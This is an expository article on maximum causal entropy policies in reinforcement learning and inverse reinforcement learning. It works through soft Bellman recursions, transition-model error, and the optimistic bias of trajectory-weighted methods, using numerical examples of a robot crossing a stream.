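# Maximum causal entropy policies and what happens when their model of the world is wrong

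## Planning with an assumed model of the world

A maximum causal entropy policy is a rule for choosing actions as randomly as possible while still fitting certain known facts or giving reward a set weight. Researchers in robotics and machine learning use such policies to control agents and in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goals behind observed behaviour. Both uses depend on an assumed model of how the world responds to actions. The rules of a board game supply that model exactly, but someone has to estimate or guess how a car will respond on a wet road, and the estimate will be somewhat wrong.

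### States, actions and rewards

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which came out of operations research in the 1950s and is named after the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov. Gleave and Toyer (2022) describe its parts in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. At each step the world is in some state s and the agent takes an action a. A transition model T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that the next state will be s′. The agent then collects a reward, a number that may depend on the state, the action and the next state. The transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to include everything about the past that affects the future. For a car, that would include speed as well as position.

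A policy π(a | s) assigns a probability to each action in each state. A deterministic policy puts all the probability in each state on one action, while a stochastic policy can spread it over several. If the transition model is right and only reward counts, some deterministic policy does at least as well as any stochastic one, so a preference for stochastic policies needs a separate reason.

*Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) analyses a world with only three states. We can illustrate it with a robot on the near bank of a stream, which can either step across on a stone or jump into the water. The jump always ends in the water. The step ends on the far bank, except that with probability ε the robot slips and falls in. The robot then stays where it landed and collects a reward of +1 per time step on the far bank or −1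 per time step in the water.

### How far ahead the planner looks

Adding up rewards that continue forever requires a rule. The most common one multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The discounted sum is called the return, and the value of a state is the expected return from that state under a given policy. With γ = 0.9, reaching the far bank is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9, and a fall is worth −9. If the stone is slippery enough that ε = 0.05, the step is worth 0.95 × 9 − 0.05 × 9 = 8.1.

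In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) interpret their results using another reading of γ, in which the process stops for good with probability 1 − γ at every step. The agent then collects rewards for 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, which is the effective horizon. A discount factor of 0.9 gives 10 steps and one of 0.99 gives 100. Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count. With γ = 0.9, everything after the tenth step carries about 35% of the total weight. Some planners instead use a hard limit, a planning horizon of H steps beyond which nothing counts.

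*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes the evaluation horizon from the planning horizon, which can differ. The evaluation horizon is part of the problem and determines how a policy's performance is measured. The planning horizon is a setting of the algorithm, and people often shorten it to save computation. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) uses "effective horizon" in another sense, for a quantity that governs how much experience an algorithm needs in undiscounted problems of fixed length.

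### Entropy and Jaynes's principle

Shannon entropy measures how uncertain the outcome of a random event is. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, it equals −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 95% of the time has about 0.29 bits, and a coin with two heads has 0. For n possible outcomes, entropy is highest when all are equally likely, and it then equals log n. Work on stochastic policies usually uses natural logarithms, which changes only the unit, so the fair coin's entropy becomes about 0.69.

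Jaynes (1957), in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, made this measure the basis of a rule for reasoning from partial knowledge, which is to choose the highest-entropy probability distribution that fits the known facts. Suppose a bus journey takes one, two or three hours, and we know only that the average is an hour and a half. An even split between one hour and two would fit, but it rules out three-hour journeys without evidence. The principle gives probabilities of about 0.616, 0.268 and 0.116 for one, two and three hours, with an entropy of 1.30 bits against 1 bit for the even split. Each probability is about 0.43 times the one before, and facts about averages always lead to such exponential weights. The result depends on how one lists the outcomes. Counting "three hours by motorway" and "three hours by the coast" as separate outcomes gives a different answer.

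Jaynes argued that choosing the highest-entropy distribution means assuming the least about whatever the facts leave open. Gleave and Toyer mention another argument, which is closer to a planner's concerns. In it, an opponent may pick the true distribution from all those that fit the known facts, and a forecaster receives a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happens. The maximum entropy forecast minimizes the worst expected penalty. This guards against bad luck or malice, but only if the true distribution fits those facts. Jaynes held that maximum entropy estimates remain the best available on the given information even where experiment contradicts them. That defends the method of inference but doesn't help someone whose information was false.

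The maximum causal entropy principle extends Jaynes's maximum entropy principle to sequences of actions. It uses causal entropy, which measures the uncertainty of each action given only what the agent has seen so far. In planning, the information taken as given includes the transition model, which specifies the probabilities of the next state.

### Measuring the error

To follow an error one needs a measure of its size. Viano and colleagues compare two transition models by taking one state and action at a time, adding up the absolute differences between the probabilities that the models give to each next state (the ℓ1 distance), and keeping the largest total:

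d = max over s, a of Σ |T(s′ | s, a) − T′(s′ | s, a)|, where the sum runs over next states s′.

This is the transition error d. Suppose the stone has a slip probability of 0.05, but the robot's model puts it at 0. For the step, the model gives the far bank probability 1 and the water 0, while the true dynamics give 0.95 and 0.05. Each probability is off by 0.05, for a total of 0.1. The model and the true dynamics agree on the jump, so d = 0.1.

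Lobel and Parr explain the same number more intuitively through the overlap between the two predictions. The overlap is the sum, over all next states, of the smaller of the two probabilities. Here, that is 0.95 for the far bank plus 0 for the water. The overlap always equals 1 minus half the ℓ1 distance. The models are identical when d = 0, and at the maximum, d = 2, they have no outcome in common for at least one state and action.

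d is a rather crude summary. Because it is a maximum, a single badly modelled action in a state the agent never visits can set its value. It also does not depend on the consequences of an error, so a 5% chance of slipping into a puddle and a 5% chance of slipping off a cliff both give 0.1.

The quantity d also describes only one step, and the effect of an error of a given size depends on the horizon. In the stream example, the robot risks a fall only once. With γ = 0.9, the model predicts a return of 9 and the true return is 8.1, an error of 0.9. With γ = 0.99, the prediction is 99 and the true return is 89.1. The error grows to 9.9, although d has not changed, because a larger γ gives more weight to the later rewards lost in a fall.

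If the risk recurs at every step, the model's errors also accumulate. Lobel and Parr prove that at least a fraction 1 − d/2 of the existing overlap between the predicted and true distributions over states survives each step, so after t steps the two still share at least (1 − d/2)ᵗ. For d = 0.1, this floor is 60% after 10 steps and 0.6% after 100. In many worlds the overlap stays well above the floor, because paths that diverge can meet again. In the worst case, a model that misses a 5% chance of slipping predicts almost nothing correctly about where the agent will be after 100 steps. A longer horizon gives the model more chances to be wrong and more steps over which each error reduces the agent's reward. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the standard bound on the error in predicted value, which accordingly has a coefficient that grows with the square of the effective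 horizon.

### Whose model is wrong, and about what

The phrase "a wrong model" covers at least three situations. In each, d compares a different pair of transition models, and a guarantee proved for one situation need not hold in another.

In the simplest case, a planner's model differs from the world it acts in. Jiang and colleagues study this case for models estimated from data. The planner treats the estimated model as exact, computes the best policy for it, and then follows that policy under the true dynamics. Estimation errors arise easily. A robot that tries the stone ten times has a 60% chance of never slipping, and if it takes the observed frequency as the probability, it will then conclude that ε = 0. One slip in ten tries would give 0.1, which is just as far off in the other direction.

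Some errors of this kind do no harm. If the robot can only step or jump, stepping is better for any ε below one half, so a planner that assumes a perfect stone still chooses correctly. If there is also a dry footbridge that takes one step longer, the harm depends on how heavily the robot discounts future reward. With γ = 0.9, the delay reduces value exactly as much as the risk does, so the bridge and the stone are both worth 8.1 and the choice does not matter. With γ = 0.99, the bridge is worth 98.0 and the stone 89.1, but the faulty model values the stone at 99, so the planner takes the stone and loses 8.9.

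In inverse reinforcement learning, a learner learns from a demonstrator's behaviour, and the two may be in different environments. Viano and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that learns from demonstrations on another car with different technical characteristics. The learner may have a perfect model of its own car and still be misled, because the demonstrations come from a different car. Similarly, suppose a demonstrator crosses water on a stone and slips off one time in twenty. If the learner has a dry stone but tries to reproduce how often the demonstrator ended up in each place, it has to jump into the water on purpose one time in twenty.

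The demonstrator can also be wrong about a shared environment that the learner knows exactly. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) cites research in cognitive science which found that people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia. Someone who does this while steering a vehicle will overshoot without meaning to, because they have a false belief about the dynamics. A learner that assumes their beliefs are correct will infer the wrong reward. At the stream, a walker who thinks the stone is safe will prefer it to the bridge, and an observer who assumes the walker knows about the slips will conclude that the walker does not much mind getting wet. More data about the stone would correct the planner's error in the earlier case, but it would not help this observer, who is mistaken about what the walker believes.

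### Why randomness might help

Intuitively, a random policy should suffer less when the model is wrong. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, trained two policies to push a puck to a goal, then placed a new obstacle in the way. The deterministic policy always used the same route and almost always hit the obstacle. The policy trained with a reward for entropy had learned many routes, some of which still worked.

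The stream example shows that this cannot be a general rule. With γ = 0.99, choosing evenly between the stone and the bridge roughly halves the robot's loss, from 8.9 to 4.5. But choosing evenly among the stone, the bridge and the jump gives an expected return of only 29, far worse than the deterministic mistake. Random choice helps when it selects actions that remain good under the true dynamics, but the planner has only its faulty model to identify them.

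For a learner, however, the randomness is an assumption about how the demonstrator behaves and offers no protection by itself. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether a mostly accurate model of the demonstrator is enough to infer a mostly accurate reward, or whether a slight error in the model can produce a large error in the reward. The planner's version of the question is also open at this point: when does a wrong transition model harm a deliberately random policy less than a deterministic one, and how does the answer change as the planner looks further ahead?

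## Choosing a policy by maximum causal entropy

Jaynes's principle applies to a forecaster who assigns probabilities to a list of outcomes all at once. An agent's choices do not fit this setup because it learns the result of each action before choosing the next. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) adapted the principle to such choices. The resulting formula takes a transition model as one of its inputs and gives the probability of every action in every state.

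### Conditioning on the past only

Suppose the robot at the stream tosses a fair coin to decide between stepping on the stone and jumping into the water, and that it slips off the stone with probability 0.05. Before the move, an onlooker has 1 bit of uncertainty about the action. Seeing where the robot lands reduces this to 0.145 bits on average, because a robot on the far bank certainly stepped on the stone and a robot in the water jumped with probability 0.95.

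The smaller figure is the ordinary conditional entropy of the action given all the states, including the state that the action produced. It is a poor measure of how randomly the robot chose, because the robot could not see the landing place in advance. Causal conditioning removes the problem by letting each action depend only on what came before it:

P(A‖S) = ∏ₜ P(aₜ | s₁, …, sₜ, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

Here A and S stand for the whole sequences of actions and states, and the double bar marks causal conditioning. In an ordinary conditional probability, every factor would contain the full state sequence, future included. The causal entropy is the expected value of −log P(A‖S), which splits into one term per step:

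H(A‖S) = Σₜ H(aₜ | s₁, …, sₜ, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

Extra information never raises uncertainty on average, so causal entropy is at least as large as the ordinary conditional entropy. In the coin example, causal entropy is the full 1 bit.

The idea came from communication theory. Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Information*, trace it to Hans Marko, who studied two-way communication in the 1960s and applied his theory to the social behaviour of two monkeys. James Massey turned Marko's work into a measure called directed information in 1990, and Gerhard Kramer introduced causally conditioned probabilities in a 1998 thesis. Tsur and colleagues give an example of why direction needs its own measure. One sequence consists of fair coin flips, and a second always shows the next flip of the first. The ordinary measure of shared information is large and the same in both directions. Directed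 information from the first sequence to the second is zero, because past and present flips don't help predict the next one.

Causal conditioning also splits the probability of a whole history into two factors:

P(S, A) = P(A‖S) × P(S‖A)

The first factor is the policy. The second is the transition model written out over time, since each state in it depends only on earlier states and actions. Ziebart and colleagues search over policies and hold the transition model fixed.

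The definition allows an action to depend on the entire past. *A Practitioner's Guide to Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Heim, 2019) gives the example of ships that pass through a channel on the way to a port. After the channel, ships from the east turn northeast around an island, and ships from the west turn northwest. An observer who knows only that a ship is in the channel would call both turns equally likely. In a Markov decision process, the state already includes the relevant past, so a policy π(a | s) is enough, and the causal entropy reduces to Σₜ H(aₜ | sₜ). Modeling the ships this way requires making each ship's origin part of the state.

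### The constrained problem

The known facts in this setting are averages of features, which are numbers attached to each state and action. One feature might be 1 whenever the robot is in the water and 0 otherwise, and its total over a journey is the time spent in the water. Ziebart and colleagues pose the following problem:

- maximise H(A‖S) over all policies,
- subject to: the expected total of each feature equals its observed average,
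- given: the transition model.

If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, any policy that matches the totals earns the same expected reward as the observed behaviour, whatever the weights. Usually many policies match, and the entropy criterion selects one of them.

The transition model determines which feature totals a policy will produce and how often the agent visits each state, which sets the weight of that state's action entropy. A wrong model can leave the problem without a solution. If a demonstrator sometimes slips off the stone into the water, but the model has no slips and no action that leads into the water, no policy can reproduce the time the demonstrator spent there. Ziebart and colleagues list achievable totals among the conditions of their derivation. This condition holds automatically when observed and predicted totals both come from the same transition model.

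The standard way to solve such a problem is to give each constraint a multiplier θᵢ and add it to the objective. This produces the Lagrangian:

Λ(π, θ) = H(A‖S) + Σᵢ θᵢ (expected total of feature i under π − observed total of feature i)

For fixed multipliers, the observed totals are constants and have no influence on the best policy. What remains is the causal entropy plus the expected sum of r(s, a) = Σᵢ θᵢ fᵢ(s, a), where fᵢ is the i-th feature. The multipliers therefore act as the weights of a reward function. Finding the weights that fit the data is the task of inverse reinforcement learning. A planner who already has a reward can skip that step, choose a temperature α, and maximise

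expected total reward + α H(A‖S).

Ziebart and colleagues use no separate temperature α. When the weights can take any value, α is unnecessary, because multiplying every weight by ten has the same effect on the policy as dividing α by ten.

Whether the constrained problem is convex depends on which variables describe the policy. This matters because a convex problem has no inferior local solutions in which an algorithm could get stuck. Ziebart and colleagues treat the problem as convex because they use the causally conditioned probabilities of whole action sequences, in which the feature totals are linear and the entropy is concave. Gleave and Toyer use the separate probabilities π(a | s) at each step and describe the problem as not convex in general, because the feature totals then contain products of the unknowns.

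### Working backwards from the last step

At the last step there is no future to consider, and the agent only has to choose action probabilities π(a) that maximise

Σₐ π(a) r(a) − α Σₐ π(a) log π(a).

The probabilities must sum to 1, which adds one more multiplier, μ. Setting the derivative with respect to π(a) to zero gives r(a) − α log π(a) − α + μ = 0. So log π(a) equals r(a)/α plus a constant that is the same for every action, and the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1 fixes the constant:

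π(a) = exp(r(a)/α) / Σ_b exp(r(b)/α)

Substituting these probabilities into the objective gives the maximum sum of reward and weighted entropy, α log Σₐ exp(r(a)/α), which is the soft value of the final state.

One step earlier, the agent faces the same problem, except that each action now also leads to states with known soft values. Adding their expected value to the immediate reward gives the soft action value Q(s, a), and the argument repeats:

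Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′), where the sum runs over next states s′

V(s) = α log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/α)

π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/α)

With a fixed planning horizon, one can set γ = 1 and apply the three lines backward from the last step to the first. Replacing the log-sum-exp in the second line with a maximum gives value iteration, the classical method for finding an optimal deterministic policy. The transition model appears only in the first line, where it is used to average V(s′). Assigning probability to the wrong next state therefore changes this average in proportion to the difference in soft value between the wrong state and the right one.

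Gleave and Toyer reach the same recursion by differentiating the whole objective with respect to every action probability at once. Each derivative contains the probability of reaching the corresponding state, and this factor cancels. A rarely visited state therefore gets the same action probabilities as it would if the agent visited it often. The recursion makes actions equally likely only where their soft action values are equal. In a state that never appears in the observed behaviour, those values come from the inferred reward and the assumed dynamics, and they generally differ between actions. Heim writes that a policy should treat all actions as equally likely in such a state, which the recursion does not generally do.

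### A two-step example

Suppose the robot starts on the near bank and makes two moves, with no discounting. On the first move, it can take the stone for a reward of 0 or the bridge, a detour, for a reward of −0.5. The bridge always leads to the far bank, while the stone leads there with probability 0.95 and into the water with probability 0.05. On the second move, a robot on the far bank can walk on for a reward of 2 or rest for a reward of 1. A robot in the water can climb out or wade, and both earn 0.

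For α = 1, the calculation starts with the second move:

V(far bank) = log(e² + e¹) = 2.313

V(water) = log(e⁰ + e⁰) = 0.693

The first move uses these values:

Q(stone) = 0.95 × 2.313 + 0.05 × 0.693 = 2.232

Q(bridge) = −0.5 + 2.313 = 1.813

The difference is 0.419, so the robot takes the stone with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.419)) = 0.603. The same steps at other temperatures give these results:

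| Temperature α | Soft value of the far bank | Probability of taking the stone | Probability of walking on from the far bank | Expected total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| approaching 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.90 |
| 0.1 | 2.00 | 0.983 | above 0.999 | 1.89 |
| 1 | 2.31 | 0.603 | 0.731 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 8.44 | 0.511 | 0.525 | 1.24 |
| growing without limit | grows without limit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.21 |

As α approaches 0, the policy approaches the optimal deterministic one, which is to take the stone and walk on. If two actions tied for best, the limit would split the probability between them. As α grows, the policy approaches choosing between the actions with equal probability at every move.

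A soft value combines expected reward with weighted entropy, so it is not a forecast of reward. At α = 10, the far bank has a soft value of 8.44, although no move there earns more than 2. Expected reward contributes 1.52 and weighted entropy contributes 6.92.

Raising the temperature also makes a fall less bad. The gap in soft value between the far bank and the water is close to 2 at low temperatures, 1.62 at α = 1 and 1.51 at α = 10. At higher temperatures the robot more often rests when it should walk on, so it has less to gain from staying dry. The planner takes this later randomness into account, so the formula differs from computing ordinary optimal values and then adding noise to the choice.

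The objective limits how much reward the policy can lose by being random. The optimal deterministic policy is one of the candidates, so the chosen policy must make up any shortfall in reward with weighted entropy. With n actions, entropy is at most log n per step, so the shortfall cannot exceed α log n per step, or α log n/(1 − γ) in total for a discounted task that never ends. In the example at α = 1, this limit is 1.39 and the actual shortfall is 0.42. An effective horizon of 100 steps instead of 10 raises the limit tenfold unless the planner lowers the temperature to match. The limit applies to reward as computed in the model, so a planner with the wrong slip probability has no such guarantee in the real world.

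### Endless tasks and continuous actions

A task without an end has no last step from which to work backwards, and the entropies of infinitely many actions can add up to infinity. Bloem and Bambos (2014), in *Infinite time horizon maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning*, solved both problems by discounting the entropy of later actions along with the features:

H = Σₜ γᵗ H(aₜ | sₜ)

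The same three equations then hold with no reference to time, and the solution is a set of soft values that the equations leave unchanged. Bloem and Bambos call the resulting rules soft Bellman policies, after the mathematician Richard Bellman, whose equation for optimal values has a maximum in place of the log-sum-exp. They tried three algorithms on a small queueing network inspired by air traffic management.

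Gleave and Toyer point to a proof that exactly one such set of soft values exists when γ is below 1. If two guesses at the soft values differ by at most x in any state, one pass through the equations leaves them differing by at most γx. Neither averaging over next states nor taking the log-sum-exp can widen the gap, and multiplying by γ shrinks it. Repeated passes therefore converge from any starting point, though slowly for long horizons, where γ is close to 1. After ten passes, the gap is at most 35% of its initial size for γ = 0.9, but may still be about 90% for γ = 0.99.

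Zhou, Bloem and Bambos (2018), in *Infinite Time Horizon Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that both the discounted problem and a version that maximises average entropy per step become convex after a change of variables. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* (2024) follows them in stating the infinite-horizon problem in terms of policies instead of causally conditioned probabilities, which are usually zero for endless action sequences because they are products of infinitely many factors.

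The argument about shrinking gaps fails without discounting, because the difference is no longer multiplied by a number below 1. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026) restore the argument for large populations of interacting agents. They subtract a common part from the transition probabilities, so that what remains sums to less than 1.

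Continuous actions generally require approximation, but Ziebart and colleagues give an exact solution for linear dynamics with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs. In one dimension, let the next state be ks + ba plus noise, and let each step cost ws² + ca². The soft value is then −Ds² plus a constant, for some number D that the recursion supplies. With m = c + b²D, where D belongs to the next step, the policy draws its action from a normal distribution:

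mean = −(kbD/m) s, variance = α/(2m)

The mean is the action the ordinary optimal controller would take, and the temperature affects only the spread around it. The spread is narrow where m is large, which is where a wrong action would do more harm. In this special case, the size of the noise in the dynamics affects only the constant, so a planner that misjudges it still computes the right policy, provided it has the correct k and b.

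### The same formula from hidden preferences

Economists arrived at these equations earlier and by another route. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares the two literatures. John Rust had published the economic version in 1987, building on Daniel McFadden's work on one-off choices. In that version, each person chooses without randomising, picking the action with the highest Q(s, a) + ε(a), where ε(a) is a private influence on the appeal of action a at that moment. For example, one walker at the stream has new shoes and another is in a hurry. The walkers know these influences but the observer does not, so their choices look random to the observer even though they follow strictly from the walkers' preferences.

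If the private influences are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, the observer's probabilities are exactly those derived above, with the distribution's scale as the temperature. The key step, given in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), is that the largest of several independent Gumbel variables with centres ν₁, ν₂, … and scale 1 is also a Gumbel variable, centred at log(e^ν₁ + e^ν₂ + …). The expected value of the best available option is therefore a log-sum-exp, up to a constant.

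The two accounts interpret the entropy term differently. Rawat and Rust show that in the economic model it equals the expected private benefit of the chosen action, which the person enjoys and the observer cannot see. In inverse reinforcement learning it is a direct preference for mixing actions, and they find it unclear why a person would have one. One possible answer they mention comes from research on one-off decisions, where entropy measures the cost of gathering information about the options. Extending this to sequences of choices would require a model of how the person's beliefs change.

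This difference matters for a planner. At α = 1, the formula has 40% of walkers taking the bridge. If they have real, private reasons for taking it, they lose nothing by doing so. A robot that copies these probabilities has no such reasons, so it gives up reward each time it takes the detour. Both accounts still need a transition model, because Q(s, a) includes the expected value of the next state. The economists' version uses the transition probabilities that the person believes.

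### A guarantee about prediction

Ziebart and colleagues offer a justification that does not depend on anyone's motives. It extends the game between a forecaster and an opponent from single forecasts to sequences. The forecaster assigns probabilities before each action, with the same logarithmic penalty. The opponent may choose any behaviour for the agent that matches the known feature totals. They prove that using the maximum causal entropy policy as the forecast minimises the worst-case expected penalty.

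Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, credit the result for single forecasts to Flemming Topsøe's work in 1979. Their short proof carries over to sequences. Take γ = 1. The penalty at one step is −log π(a | s) = (V(s) − Q(s, a))/α, and Q(s, a) is the reward plus the expected soft value of the next state. When one adds up the expected penalties over all steps, the soft value of each later state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. What remains is

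expected total penalty = (V(s₁) − expected total reward)/α.

The reward is a weighted sum of the features, and every permitted behaviour has the same feature totals. The forecast therefore incurs the same expected penalty whatever the opponent does, and that penalty equals the policy's own causal entropy. No other forecast can guarantee a lower penalty, because the opponent could have the agent follow the maximum causal entropy policy, and the best forecast of actions drawn from known probabilities is those probabilities.

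The cancellation depends on the transition model. One copy of each soft value comes from the state the agent reaches, and the other comes from the model's prediction of that state. They cancel on average only if the model agrees with the true dynamics. Otherwise, each step leaves a remainder equal to the difference between the two expectations of V(s′), divided by α. If d is the transition error, this remainder can be as large as d/2 times the range of the soft values, divided by α. In the two-step example at α = 1, a model without slips leaves a remainder of −0.05 × 1.62 = −0.08 each time the agent uses the stone. The penalty then depends on how often the agent uses the stone, and the opponent may be able to exploit this. The other half of the proof also fails, because a policy that matches the feature totals in the model will generally produce different totals in the world, so it may not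 be among the behaviours the opponent can choose.

Gleave and Toyer make a similar cancellation when they derive the method from maximum likelihood. They note that the cancellation requires the demonstrator to act in the environment the model describes. Even then, it is only approximate for a finite set of demonstrations, because the observed frequencies of next states will differ somewhat from the true probabilities.

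The experiments of Ziebart and colleagues meet these conditions. In one, simulated mechanics tested and replaced parts of a car that would not start, and the task was to predict their next action. The maximum causal entropy forecast did better than one based on the past frequencies of actions, even with a tenth of the training data. The forecaster used the same network of fault probabilities that generated the breakdowns, so the experiment did not test a forecaster with a mistaken view of how cars fail.

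The guarantee also covers only prediction: it limits how badly one can predict a demonstrator's actions, but sets no minimum on the reward a robot earns by following the policy. Grünwald and Dawid take no position on whether worst-case reasoning is a good basis for inference, and warn that it has problems of its own. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) keeps a worst-case guarantee on prediction but replaces the entropy with a broader class of measures.

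A later journal article, *The Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy for Estimating Interacting Processes* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2013), describes the method more generally as estimating an unknown process from its interactions with a known one. The unknown process can be either the policy or the dynamics. *Discriminative System Identification via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* applies the principle to the dynamics, estimating how observations respond to a sequence of actions. However, the theorem covers only one unknown process at a time, so applying it twice does not give a guarantee for the pair when both the policy and the dynamics are uncertain.

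## Why the environment's own randomness is left out

Causal entropy measures the randomness in an agent's choices but not in how the environment responds. Using the entropy of the whole trajectory (the full sequence of states and actions) or weighting each trajectory by its reward may seem simpler. Both methods give the causal policy when every action has only one possible outcome, but they distort it when outcomes are random.

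Suppose an agent can either take a sure payoff of 1 or enter a lottery that pays +3 or −3 with equal probability. The lottery's average payoff is 0, so at a temperature of 1 the causal policy enters it with probability e⁰/(e⁰ + e¹) ≈ 0.27.

### Entropy over whole trajectories

Taking minus the logarithm of a trajectory's probability and averaging turns the product of policy and transition model into a sum. For a known starting state, Gleave and Toyer split the entropy of the trajectory this way:

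H(S, A) = Σₜ H(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) + Σₜ H(aₜ | sₜ)

The second sum is the causal entropy. The first is the transition entropy, which measures how unpredictable the next state remains once the agent has acted. The agent cannot change how random an action's outcome is, but it can choose actions with more random outcomes, and maximising the total favours those actions.

Counting the environment's randomness adds α times the transition entropy to the value of each action in the recursion. The lottery's value rises by log 2 = 0.69, and the probability of entering it rises from 0.27 to 0.42. The bonus does not depend on the stakes. A coin toss with nothing at stake earns the same 0.69, and a roll of a thousand-sided die earns 6.9, provided each result counts as a separate state.

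In the two-move stream example at α = 1, the causal policy takes a stone with a 5% slip probability 60% of the time and a stone that never slips 62% of the time. Including transition entropy raises the first figure to 65% and leaves the second at 62%. The robot now takes a slippery stone more often than a safe one, because the uncertainty about whether it will fall in adds entropy. Such a planner would also favor places where its model overestimates the noise.

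Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, call this extra term "bonus entropy" and credit the causal method with removing it. But the term is sometimes useful. *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2023) maximises trajectory entropy to gather varied data about an unknown environment. An explorer has some reason to visit noisy states, because their transition probabilities take more samples to estimate. *A reinforcement learning approach to rare trajectory sampling* (2020) points out that a policy for making trajectories as close to equally likely as possible would have to include the environment's entropy, which standard maximum entropy reinforcement learning does not do.

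### Weighting trajectories by reward

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), published two years before the causal method, applied Jaynes's principle to whole paths. In a deterministic environment, its model gives each path a probability proportional to exp(total reward). In the paper's example, three routes from A to B are equally good, and two of them begin with the same turn. If a driver chooses each turn by the value of the best route beyond it, the separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. Weighting whole routes gives all three routes the same probability of one third.

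In a stochastic environment, luck also helps determine the path. The 2008 model therefore multiplies each weight by the probabilities of the transitions along the way:

P(path) ∝ exp(total reward) × ∏ₜ T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

This changes the choice in the lottery. The sure payoff has weight e¹ = 2.72, a win has weight ½e³ = 10.04, and a loss has weight ½e⁻³ = 0.02, so the agent enters the lottery with probability 10.07/12.79 = 0.79. Within the model, an agent that enters wins with probability 10.04/10.07 = 0.9975, even though the coin is fair in the transition model it was given.

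No real policy could produce these numbers. The model gives winning a total probability of 0.785, but even an agent that always plays wins only half the time. Gleave and Toyer attribute the discrepancy to the model's assumption that an agent can obtain an outcome of probability p by giving up −log p in reward. For a win at even odds, this subtracts 0.69 from the reward of 3, leaving 2.31, which is well above the sure payoff of 1.

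On this scale, a one-in-a-thousand chance subtracts only 6.9 from a payoff's value, so a ticket that pays 10 with that probability and otherwise nothing has a value of about 3.1, when its true average is 0.01. Losses have little effect on the value. If the losing side of the original lottery paid −100 instead of −3, the 2008 model would still enter with probability 0.79, while the causal policy would almost never enter.

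The same optimism appears in the recursion. With α = 1 and no discounting, the 2008 algorithm computes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log Σ T(s′ | s, a) exp(V(s′)), where the sum runs over next states s′

The causal recursion uses the plain average of V(s′) instead of the logarithm of the average of exp V(s′). Averaging exponentials gives most weight to the best outcome, so a good result with a modest probability can outweigh a terrible one.

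The algorithm then runs forward with the supplied transition model to count how often the agent visits each state. In a stochastic environment, this forward pass is inconsistent with the backward pass. In the lottery, the backward pass produces a policy suited to someone who nearly always wins, but in the forward pass that policy loses half its bets. Its expected payoff is 0.21, compared with 0.73 for the causal policy.

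### Choosing with knowledge of the future

Ziebart and colleagues presented the product formula as an approximation. They started by imagining that the random result of every possible action was already fixed. Given those results, the environment is deterministic, so the path weights apply, and one can average over the possible sets of results.

In the lottery, this means the agent enters with probability 0.88 if the ticket is a winner and 0.02 if it is a loser, for an average of 0.45. To do this, the agent would have to see the result before choosing, which causal conditioning rules out.

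The averaging usually takes too much computation, so the 2008 paper assumes that randomness has a limited effect on behaviour and that the sum of path weights is the same for every set of results. In the lottery, the sum is 22.8 when the ticket wins and 2.8 when it loses. Treating the two as equal gives the winning case about eight times as much influence as the losing one, which raises the probability of entering from 0.45 to 0.79.

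In their 2010 paper on causal entropy, Ziebart and colleagues criticised this family of methods for assuming that future states are known in advance. The paper's worst-case guarantee on prediction does not extend to methods that maximise joint or ordinary conditional entropy and then average over the future. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* raises a related objection that the best distribution over paths may not be the product of a policy and the true dynamics, in which case no agent could carry it out.

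Ziebart, Maas and colleagues made an intermediate attempt in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*. They called their 2008 treatment of randomness approximate and proposed maximising entropy relative to the paths that the dynamics would produce without control. The formula they printed averages the sum of path weights over next states. Replacing that sum with its logarithm gives the causal recursion.

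### Learning only from the lucky

The 2008 formula also arises from a different line of work, which treats choosing actions as statistical inference. In *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, Levine (2018) labels each step "optimal" or "not optimal", with exp(reward) as the probability of "optimal". He then infers which actions an agent probably took, given that every step was labeled "optimal". This requires that no reward be positive, which can be arranged by subtracting a constant from all of them.

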